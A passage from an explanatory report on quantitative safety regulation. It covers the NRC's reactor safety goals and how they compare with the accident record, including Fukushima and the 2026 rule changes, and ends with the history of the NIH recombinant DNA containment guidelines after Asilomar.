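The Commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about such a small added risk. It also noted that a larger one would not necessarily be significant. The percentage was therefore a judgement about what people should accept, although the background risks came from statistics. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a revision that the NRC never issued, explains that the agency was discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths".

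A risk of 1 in 500,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 7,000 over a 70-year life, which is about 140 times the lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million that the FDA used for animal drugs. The number of people exposed differs, since a food additive can reach the whole population and only a small share of Americans live within 10 miles of a reactor. The agencies also had different aims. The FDA wanted a risk close to zero, while the NRC wanted one that was small compared with the risk people already faced.

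The strictness of the cancer objective also depends on the area over which the NRC averages the risk. The 1983 version counted everyone within 50 miles, and the NRC later reduced the radius to 10 miles. The larger circle has 25 times the area, and most people in its outer part would receive little radiation, so including them lowered the average. If people were spread evenly and all the harm fell within 10 miles, the change would have made the objective 25 times stricter.

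Neither objective limits the total number of deaths. If a million people lived within 10 miles of a plant that just met the cancer objective, the expected toll would be two deaths a year. With 10,000 residents, it would be one death every 50 years, and the NRC would judge both plants equally safe. The advisory committee had pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective measured individual risk, despite the Commission's name for it. Two deaths a year would still compare well with the estimates for coal, but the second goal was about society as a whole, and the Commission did not set a separate number for it.

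### Which estimate counts

Analysts can be very unsure how often a reactor accident would happen, so the Commission also had to choose which estimate to compare with the objectives. It chose the mean, which gives considerable weight to pessimistic possibilities. For example, an analyst may be 90% sure that a plant would suffer core damage once in 100,000 years, but see a 10% chance that the true figure is once in 1,000 years. The mean is 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1.1 times in 10,000 years. This is about eleven times the frequency the analyst thinks most likely, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely possibility.

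Using the mean helps only with uncertainties that the analyst has recognised. The Commission acknowledged that a lack of experience with severe accidents left important uncertainties, including how a melting core behaves and how well a containment withstands it. It wanted regulators to support the calculations with traditional engineering arguments and to keep several layers of protection.

### The core damage benchmark

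Calculating deaths near a particular plant requires assumptions about the weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation. Core damage frequency is simpler to calculate. It is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which the nuclear fuel is seriously damaged. The 1983 trial goals had included a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, but the Commission dropped it from the final policy. The Commission instead promised to pursue rules that would give reasonable assurance that no such accident would happen at an American plant.

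In June 1990 the Commission brought back the 1 in 10,000 figure. It told its staff in *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990), the memorandum recording its decision, that the figure was "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. The Commission also accepted a second figure for new versions of existing reactor designs: if the core was damaged, the containment should have no more than a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The advisory committee valued having both figures because a plant with excellent core protection could otherwise have a weak containment.

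A hundred reactors that each just met the core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year would together average one core damage accident a century. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that the frequency was below the benchmark would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or 300 years for a hundred reactors. The NRC therefore had to rely on calculation even for this benchmark, the least demanding of its numbers.

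The benchmark mainly affects what the NRC can require of plants it has already licensed. The agency must ensure adequate protection whatever the cost. Beyond that, its rules allow it to order an improvement only if the extra protection is substantial and justifies the expense. The staff treat a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial. A plant already at the benchmark could achieve this only by eliminating every chance of core damage. Smaller reductions can also qualify, but the case for them depends more on other evidence, such as how well the containment would hold.

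The goals therefore also restrain the regulator. Chilk describes them as guidance on "how far to go when proposing safety enhancements". This protects companies from repeated demands for small improvements and lets the agency concentrate on larger risks. But if a calculation makes a plant look safer than it is, the goals can prevent a useful improvement. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) reports that a representative of Public Citizen at a 1999 workshop doubted that the calculations were valid and feared that the agency would use revised goals to relax its rules.

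### The large release that nobody could define

In the 1986 policy, the Commission also asked the staff to examine a proposal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It did not specify how much material would count as large. The Commission wanted a simple substitute for the health objectives, so that the staff could judge a plant without calculating deaths in the surrounding area.

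In 1989 the staff proposed to count any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The Commission rejected this definition because it depended on the site. The same release could kill someone near one plant and nobody near another, where the closest house was farther away. In 1990 the staff instead proposed a fixed amount of radioactivity, large enough to kill at least one person at a typical site. The Commission approved this in 1991.

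In its June 1990 memorandum, the Commission had said that the one-in-a-million limit was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. When the staff worked through possible definitions, they found that the two differed by several orders of magnitude.

The objective for early deaths shows the reason most clearly. It permits an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. If a large release happens once in a million years, it would have to kill half the people living within a mile to bring their average risk up to that level. Few releases would kill that many, since the wind carries the material in one direction and many people would have time to leave. If 1,000 people live within a mile and each release is just large enough to kill one of them, their average risk is 1 in a billion a year, which is 1/500 of what the objective allows.

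The staff recommended abandoning the effort to write a definition, and the Commission agreed in June 1993. The advisory committee supported the decision because a definition that matched the health objectives would have been redundant, and one that did not would have replaced them with a new policy. The Commission had picked a round number before deciding what the number would measure, and it turned out to represent a very different level of safety from the one the Commission had adopted.

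A later substitute avoided this problem because the staff derived it from the health objective. In 1997 they proposed a limit of one "large early release" per 100,000 reactor-years, meaning a release that escapes before people nearby have evacuated and could kill some of them soon afterwards. NRC (1997) describes this limit as a stand-in for the objective on early deaths. A plant at this limit meets the objective as long as such a release kills, on average, no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. The new limit was ten times as high as the old one, but it counted only early releases.

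### What the goals leave out

The Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from maintenance records, but there are no comparable records of attacks on reactors, and attackers can choose the weakest point. The Commission promised to do whatever was necessary to keep these risks very low. It also excluded the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle, whose risks it had examined separately and found to be small.

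The goals also place no limit on contaminated land. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but could not find a sound basis for a number. In 1985 a group of senior NRC staff recommended leaving out the non-monetary value of lost natural and cultural resources because it was hard to quantify.

The agency's cost-benefit calculations accounted for property damage indirectly. The 1983 trial policy had valued each person-rem of radiation avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or the same total dose shared among several people. The Atomic Industrial Forum had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, so the NRC's figure was equivalent to about $10 million per life. The staff group concluded that this was enough to cover damage to property outside the plant as well. The calculation helps the agency decide which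 improvements are worth their cost, but it sets no limit on how much land a reactor accident may make uninhabitable.

The staff returned several times to the question of a goal for land contamination. In 1997 they noted that Chernobyl, the 1986 disaster in Soviet Ukraine, had shown that contamination could be one of an accident's main effects on society. In 2000 they agreed that a goal for land would send a clear message, but recommended against a numerical one because their models were too weak. They suggested adding a statement that there should be no adverse effect on the environment. The Commission rejected that wording and then declined to issue the revised policy. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Commission decided to update its cost-benefit guidance instead of setting a goal for property damage.

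This omission is more serious than the others because measures that help a plant meet the health objectives can leave the contamination unchanged. If everyone near a reactor leaves in time, there may be no deaths from radiation sickness and few from cancer, but the same amount of radioactive material still falls on their homes. It was hard to calculate how much land an accident would contaminate, which was a good reason to distrust a precise limit, but the Commission adopted an objective for cancer deaths even though those calculations were also very uncertain.

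### Why the numbers did not become licensing requirements

In its June 1990 memorandum, the Commission also refused to make the health objectives compulsory. The agency had reviewed risk calculations for a sample of plants and found that the plants did better than the objectives, but the results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Some influences on safety, such as how well people run a plant, were also hard to put into numbers.

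An operator could meet a numerical requirement by improving the plant's equipment or by changing the assumptions in the calculation, and a regulator might struggle to tell which it had done. The Commission instead continued to judge adequate protection for each plant and its site, and presumed that a plant was safe enough if its operator followed the agency's detailed rules. Inspectors can check compliance with many of those rules directly.

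The advisory committee also opposed applying the goals to individual licences, but it wanted them to have more influence. In 1989 it argued that the NRC should judge its rules as a whole by whether the plants licensed under them met the goals as a group. Otherwise "adequate protection" would mean following the rules, and the agency would have no independent way to tell whether the rules were adequate. The Commission agreed that the staff should aim for the goals when writing or revising rules, but saw no need to link the goals formally to the legal standard.

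The NRC was also unwilling to tighten the benchmark for new designs. By 1990, General Electric and the industry's research institute had set themselves a core damage target of 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the NRC's. *SECY-90-16* (Chilk, 1990) records that the NRC praised them for this but refused on 26 June to adopt the figure.

British regulators use an upper and a lower limit. They generally regard a member of the public's risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million a year. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1998 the NRC's advisory committee suggested considering a similar structure, with immediate action above an upper limit and no action below the goal. The staff replied that American rules already had three such regions, as Travers reported in 2000.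 However, the boundary of the top region was "adequate protection", which had not been defined numerically.

The two American health objectives together permit an added risk of about 1 in 400,000 a year, which falls in Britain's middle region. A British operator at that level would still have to look for reasonable improvements, while an American operator whose plant meets the objectives can use that fact to argue against further improvements.

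## How reactor safety goals compare with accident experience

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had together run for 15,247 years, so if each had just met the benchmark, about 1.5 core damage accidents would have been expected. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight. He leaves out experimental reactors and includes only accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel:

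- Saint-Laurent A-1 in France (1969), where 50 kilograms of fuel melted
- Three Mile Island (1979)
- Saint-Laurent A-2 (1980)
- Chernobyl (1986)
- Greifswald 5 in East Germany (1989), soon after the reactor entered service
- Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011), which lost their cooling after an earthquake and tsunami

### Eight accidents or three

If accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k accidents is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. With m = 1.5, the chance of no accidents is 22%, of one 33%, of two 25%, and of three or more about 19%. The chance of eight or more is about 2 in 10,000.

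The same history can therefore be strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000 or quite compatible with it, depending on what the analyst counts.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many at the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reactors on Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.02% |
| The same list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4% |
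| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 2% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,100 | 19% |

Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed operating years to the total. This is the right way to estimate how often an average reactor suffers core damage. But the Poisson formula also assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

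If every accident damaged three reactors at once, an average of 0.5 accidents over the whole period would keep the expected number of damaged reactors at 1.5. The chance of eight or more damaged reactors would then be about 1.4%, some 80 times as high as if each reactor had failed independently.

The count also depends on how much fuel has to melt. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites a common definition, under which about 1% of the core has to melt, and counts only five accidents, leaving out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald. This definition is closer to what the NRC means by core damage, which is damage bad enough to threaten public health if the radioactive material escaped. Nobody had settled on a counting rule before the accidents happened, so analysts on either side can choose one that suits them.

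### The manufacturers' predictions

Raju was more concerned with the much lower figures that reactor companies and officials were quoting in India than with the benchmark. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its new EPR reactor at about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Westinghouse gave about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for Russian reactors at Kudankulam. If the world's existing reactors had been as safe as the EPR was supposed to be, the expected number of accidents by 2012 would have been about 0.01, and even three would be almost impossible to explain as bad luck.

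Past accident rates may not apply to the EPR and AP1000, which were new designs that had not yet operated. Raju allowed for progress by assuming that the accident rate fell steadily as the industry gained experience, and still found the companies' figures highly improbable. However, he assumed that safety had improved by no more than a factor of 50. If the rate had fallen that much over the period while producing eight accidents, it would have ended at around 1 in 24,000, still about 60 times Areva's figure. His result therefore depends largely on this assumption. Raju does establish that the companies were claiming a several-hundredfold improvement over the historical average, for which they had no operating evidence.

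Raju also points out that suppliers refused to accept liability for accidents in India, although Indian law limited total compensation to about 25 billion rupees. If the chance of an accident at Kudankulam were 1 in 10 million a year, insuring that amount should cost about 2,500 rupees a year, roughly the price of a restaurant meal. The refusal may suggest that suppliers doubted the risk was so low, but a company may refuse even a tiny chance of ruin, and Raju acknowledges that a future government might ignore the limit.

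A large error in a prediction can show up quickly in operation. Raju gives the example of Boeing, which estimated that the batteries of its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000. Reactor predictions are harder to check because there are far fewer reactors, and it may take decades for a new design to build up enough operating experience to test even a modest claim.

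### Which reactors belong in the comparison

After Fukushima, critics asked why the NRC still relied on calculations when it could use the accident record. Four NRC staff members (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) replied in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that a worldwide accident rate treats all reactors as interchangeable. It counts a Soviet reactor from the 1970s the same as an American one with decades of safety improvements, and a plant on a tsunami-prone coast the same as one beside a river in Illinois.

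The estimated accident rate can vary greatly depending on which reactors are counted. Siu and colleagues list estimates based on the accident record that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The highest counts only boiling water reactors with containments of the same general types as Fukushima's. These reactors had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years. The analyst chose this group because of the Fukushima accident, which makes a high rate almost inevitable, even though the group may seem the most relevant.

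Individual studies of 61 American reactors gave core damage frequencies between about 4 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year, with an average of 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, Siu and colleagues convert this to a 0.5% chance of a core damage accident in the United States each year, or about 5% over a decade. Similar studies from the 1990s had implied twice that risk. The drop came partly from improvements to the plants and partly from changes in the models.

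The American record does not show which of the two approaches is right. From one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, Siu and colleagues estimate a plausible range for the accident rate of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, which includes the benchmark and most of the plant studies' estimates. At the benchmark rate, there was about a 32% chance of at least one accident in that time. American reactors then ran for about 3,440 reactor-years from 1980 without another accident, but by the rule of three this shows only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,150.

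Siu and colleagues are right that a regulator cannot use a world average to decide whether a particular plant needs another pump. Their claim that risk assessments do not make predictions is less convincing. They compare an assessment to the odds for a pair of dice, which do not predict the next roll. But a gambler can learn from enough rolls that the dice are loaded, and an analyst can learn from enough reactor-years that a calculated frequency is wrong. Siu and colleagues do accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when there is a large gap between the record and the calculations.

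Some parts of the calculations have matched experience well. NRC studies found that the failure rates assumed for pumps, valves and similar components generally agreed with operating records. Calculated and observed reliability were also reasonably close for four of the five types of safety system compared. These checks do not show whether the list of accident sequences is complete.

### What near misses add

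Precursor analysis uses near misses to get more information from the record. Analysts estimate the chance that further failures would have turned each near miss into core damage, then add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years of operation. For example, if 1,000 reactor-years produced no core damage but included one event with a 1 in 100 chance of core damage and ten with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the total would be 0.02 accidents. The estimated core damage frequency would be 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year.

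Wheatley and colleagues found that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and they attributed the drop to new equipment and lessons from the accident. They also made rougher estimates for other regions.

| Region | Reactor-years | Estimated core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, without the major accident | Added by the major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
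| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima and related events) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The American figure since 1980 is close to the average from the plant studies. This agreement is the best evidence that the calculations for Western reactors are about right, and the American figure is based on hundreds of events rather than a handful. The agreement also weakens Raju's assumption that safety could not have improved more than fiftyfold.

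But the evidence is not fully independent, because analysts use the same kind of plant models to judge how close each near miss came to disaster. An error in the models can therefore affect both sides of the comparison. Wheatley and colleagues report that NRC models did not capture 30% of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010. For events outside the United States, they had to infer the chance of core damage from each event's score on an international severity scale, which is very imprecise.

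The method also works badly for rare disasters that produce few warnings. Including the Fukushima events makes the estimated rate for Japan, South Korea and India almost ten times as high. Without them, the rate is similar to western Europe's, so an analyst making the same comparison in 2010 would probably have seen nothing unusual about Japan.

### Very low figures from restarted Japanese plants

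Japan shut down its reactors after the accident and allowed some to restart under stricter rules. Their owners must now carry out and publish risk assessments every five years. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for 11 restarted reactors with those for American reactors of the same generation and general type.

The reported core damage frequency averaged 2.5 in a million per year for the Japanese plants and about 24 in a million for the American ones. Some of these older Japanese reactors appeared as safe as the newest American designs. The comparison covers only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, such as pipe breaks and equipment failures, and excludes those caused by earthquakes and tsunamis.

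Narukawa and colleagues looked for an explanation:

- Japanese analysts assume lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases by a factor of ten.
- New emergency facilities built after Fukushima reduce the calculated risk, but only by about half.
- Some Japanese plants switch automatically to a second source of cooling water, but so do some American ones.
- The American studies are mostly older, but the year of a study had no clear relationship with its result.

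The paper concludes that the difference probably reflects data and modelling choices as well as equipment, and should not be taken to mean that the plants are ten times safer. It did not rerun the models with American data, so it cannot establish how much each factor contributes. Nor does it show that the American figures are correct.

If the reported average is right, these 11 reactors would together have one such accident every 36,000 years, so no one will be able to check that average against experience soon. In the meantime, an owner can use a low estimate to argue that a plant already meets its safety goal and needs no improvement.

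### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi. The reactors shut down, but their fuel would keep producing heat for a long time, and the plant needed electricity to cool it. The backup diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and disabled 12 of the 13 generators.

Raju shows how badly a calculation that treats generator failures as independent would underestimate the risk. If each of the 13 generators has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, such a calculation puts the chance that exactly 12 fail at about 1 in 100 billion. But if a wave large enough to flood them arrives once in 1,000 years, the chance of losing them is at least 1 in 1,000 a year, and adding more generators on the same low ground would hardly reduce it.

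Professional analysts know about shared causes. The model for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, includes 350 groups of components that might fail together, according to Wheatley and colleagues. The bigger problem at Fukushima was the estimate of how high a tsunami could be. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had planned for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company asked for further research before acting. A risk assessment that assumed a maximum of 6 metres would have missed the accident, even if it modelled the generators carefully.

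An estimate of core damage frequency is only as reliable as the estimates of rare natural hazards used to calculate it. These are often much less reliable than the data on pumps and valves, because a large tsunami may hit a given stretch of coast only once in many centuries.

A neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, also flooded but avoided core damage. One of its four outside power lines survived, and its operators restored cooling. Precursor analysis is useful here because Daini would count as a success in a simple tally of accidents.

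### Damage that the goals do not count

The American health objectives count only early deaths and cancer deaths near a plant, so they make Fukushima look much less serious than it was. Nobody died of radiation sickness, and evacuation and sheltering kept most people's doses low. But more than 150,000 people left their homes, some for years. Japanese authorities have attributed over 2,000 later deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships of the disaster, many of them among elderly people who had to leave hospitals and care homes.

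Fukushima would not count toward the NRC's limit on large early releases either, because people had time to leave. According to figures collected by Siu and colleagues, evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident, and the first reactor released its radioactive material at about 15 hours. They therefore treat Chernobyl as the world's only large early release. Yet Fukushima released about 11,000 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived contaminant, 110 times the amount that Finland and Canada use to define a large release.

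It makes sense for a measure of early deaths to exclude a release that people had time to escape, but none of the NRC's other goals counts the resulting contamination either.

### The American debate after 2011

In August 2012 the NRC's staff offered the Commission three options for dealing with economic damage. The Commission could leave its rules alone, update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore broader changes, including a policy on property damage modelled on the 1986 safety goals. The advisory committee recommended exploring broader changes. Three of its members dissented, partly because they thought better guidance could fix inconsistencies while keeping the rules stable.

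In March 2013 the Commission chose to update the guidance. According to the NRC, the Commission also said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection of health and safety.

There is a reasonable case for leaving property losses out of the safety goals. The law requires the NRC to protect health and safety, and money can compensate for lost property but not for deaths. Property damage also depends on how much contamination a government will accept before it lets people return, which the plant's operator does not control. Including economic losses need not make nuclear power look bad, however. Wheatley and colleagues assume an average cost of $100 billion per core damage accident and a frequency of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The expected cost is $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which they say is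 several times less than the external costs of fossil fuels.

But an average doesn't show how concentrated the losses are. Most years have none, and then one region may lose $100 billion or more. The cost-benefit approach can also miss improvements that mainly protect land, because the NRC weighs an upgrade's costs only after finding that it would provide a substantial gain in protection. A filter that traps radioactive material leaving a damaged reactor could keep a large area from being contaminated, but if people would have evacuated anyway, the health benefit may be too small to pass that test.

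### The 2026 licensing rule

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors that took effect on 29 April. Unlike the older rules, Part 53 covers designs that do not use water for cooling, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Companies can still apply under the older rules.

Core damage frequency does not suit every new reactor design. In reactors that use liquid fuel, for instance, melting is not a useful sign of an accident. The NRC's 2024 proposal would have required applicants to use a comprehensive measure of a plant's total risk. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed the idea as a possible basis for regulating all types of reactor, but noted that it differed from how the agency had used such measures before.

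Officials said they had changed the proposal's section on health objectives, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The final rule refers to the objectives without making them binding. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for allowing applicants to use overall risk measures without clearly stating the acceptable level of risk. The institute expects most companies to fall back on the established benchmarks because a regulator is more likely to accept them. Those benchmarks would then act as a standard, although the rule does not set one.

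The objectives therefore keep the non-binding status they have had since 1986. The argument for keeping them non-binding is stronger for new designs, because their risk calculations rest on even less experience. But the older rules relied on detailed engineering requirements that the industry had refined over decades. If regulators instead give applicants more freedom over design and justify it with risk calculations, it becomes more important to specify the result those calculations must reach.

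### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed changing a different part of its rules, which requires operators to keep radiation doses to workers and the public "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limits. The proposal would remove this requirement and put more weight on fixed limits and thresholds. It follows a 2025 executive order from President Trump that told the agency to reconsider ALARA and the scientific model behind it. The NRC opened the proposal to public comment for 45 days and would still have to adopt a final rule before the change took effect.

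ALARA makes most sense if every dose of radiation carries some risk, as the linear no-threshold model assumes. The FDA proposed the same kind of straight-line model for carcinogens in 1979. The NRC now thinks the model can lead to excessive caution at very low doses. It also argues that "reasonably achievable" is subjective, so inspectors may enforce it inconsistently. NRC (2026) says that existing dose limits are well below levels with known health effects, and that ALARA can add costs without measurably improving safety.

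A lack of measurable benefit is weak evidence that there is no benefit. The annual dose limit for a member of the public is 0.1 rem, which is lower than the dose in Weinberg's example of an experiment that would need eight billion mice.

If the linear model is right, exposure at the limit of 0.1 rem a year adds a 1 in 20,000 risk of cancer death for each year of exposure, based on a common estimate of 5 cancer deaths for every 10,000 person-rem. That is 25 times the average risk that the NRC's cancer objective permits near a reactor. In practice, plants keep public doses far below the limit. The proposal includes a separate threshold for radioactive releases that is meant to preserve a wide margin, so removing ALARA would not simply let doses rise to 0.1 rem.

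The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry and regulators a total of about $10.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every benefit. That is a small sum for a rule that covers all NRC licensees, not just power plants. Besides removing ALARA, the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits, and would let the agency grant exceptions to the public limits case by case.

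Fixed limits are easier to understand and enforce, and companies know when they have done enough. But once companies meet a limit, they are under much less pressure to reduce the risk further, even when the improvements would be cheap.

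## Recombinant DNA: strict containment, later relaxed

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop doing certain gene-splicing experiments. The technique was about two years old and had not harmed anyone, but nobody could estimate its risks.

In a typical experiment, researchers use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and insert a piece of DNA from another species. They put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Biologists worried that a laboratory worker might carry a modified strain out of the building, and that the strain might spread a toxin gene, antibiotic resistance or DNA from a cancer virus.

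*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the concern to 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing experiments with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed one part of the work, putting a hybrid containing that DNA into *E. coli*, after another biologist telephoned to object. Berg later chaired the committee that wrote the 1974 letter, which asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.

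The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met for a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should wait. Only four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause. A draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommends starting with strict protection and adjusting it as assessments of the risks change.

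### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each kind to a level of containment. They did not set an acceptable level of risk. The guidelines stated that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known without experimental data.

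*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a scheme with four levels of physical containment, each adding to the one below.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory hygiene, with work on open benches |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of spray |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows into the laboratory, and cabinets for all work with open vessels |
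| P4 | An isolated building or area with air locks, showers and treatment of air and waste |

The guidelines also relied on biological containment, the use of organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut, with plasmids that cannot spread by themselves. EK2 required a weakened version of K-12 and tests showing that no more than 1 in 100 million cells could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

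The EK2 standard set a numerical limit on survival rather than harm. At the permitted survival rate, if a worker swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the chance that any would pass on the foreign DNA would be about 1 in 100,000. But a 10-litre culture might contain 10 trillion bacteria, and 100,000 of them could survive a spill.

The guidelines barred six kinds of work:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or cancer viruses
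- deliberately cloning genes for powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species
- giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment
- releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless NIH's advisory committee made an exception

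To see how the scheme worked, suppose a researcher wanted to isolate a chicken gene:

1. If the researcher cut up all the chicken's DNA and inserted the fragments at random, the experiment needed P3 and EK2. Some fragments might contain harmful genes that nobody had identified.
2. If the researcher first purified the gene to at least 99% and showed that it was free of harmful genes, either safeguard could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
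3. Once the researcher had a thoroughly studied clone with no harmful genes, further work needed only P2 and EK1.

Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA required P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, because the fragments might include viruses that infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do these experiments.

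Laboratories could show that they complied with the rules before an experiment began. An inspector could check which way the air flowed, and NIH certified EK2 strains from test data. But compliance did not show that the rules matched the right safeguards to each experiment. NIH acknowledged in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in the rules rested mainly on scientists' judgement. A British working party produced broadly similar guidelines in the same year but did not prohibit any experiments.

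### The evidence that changed the rules

Researchers could not learn much about the risks without doing some of the experiments that worried them. *Trust in Science* describes containment as an attempt to escape this problem. Containment let researchers study the dangers, though some risk remained.

The first major reassessment concerned the host bacterium, K-12, which specialists met to examine in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a disease-causing organism (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). Two British scientists had already told the Asilomar conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such points.

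Another argument, based on evolution, was that foreign genes would usually be a burden to a bacterium. In an example from the National Institutes of Health, a modified strain starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural counterpart. It falls to one cell in a million after about 200 generations, or roughly eight days if a generation takes an hour. The argument fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, as antibiotic resistance does in a patient taking antibiotics. It also doesn't rule out harm to the first person infected.

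NIH scientists led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested one of the feared routes directly by putting DNA from polyoma virus into K-12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. Polyoma infects mice easily and can cause tumours in newborn laboratory animals, but it does not appear to infect people, so the scientists could test for the danger with little risk to people. In results published in 1979, mice did not become infected when they ate or were injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA. Some versions with two copies joined end to end could infect mice by injection, though much less readily than the virus itself. For polyoma, the only virus tested, putting the DNA into bacteria had therefore made it less dangerous, but not harmless in every form.

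By 1983, Talbot writes, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Some early supporters of caution had changed their minds. Curtiss, a microbiologist who had joined the 1974 pause, came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for looser rules.

### How the limits came down

NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, and Talbot describe.

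| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and no rules for those that seemed least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, with many researchers needing to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host organisms and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption of research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
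| April 1982 | Advance review for certain experiments only |

The exemptions mattered because about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12. In April 1981 David Baltimore, an organiser of the Asilomar conference, and another scientist proposed turning the NIH guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A review group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

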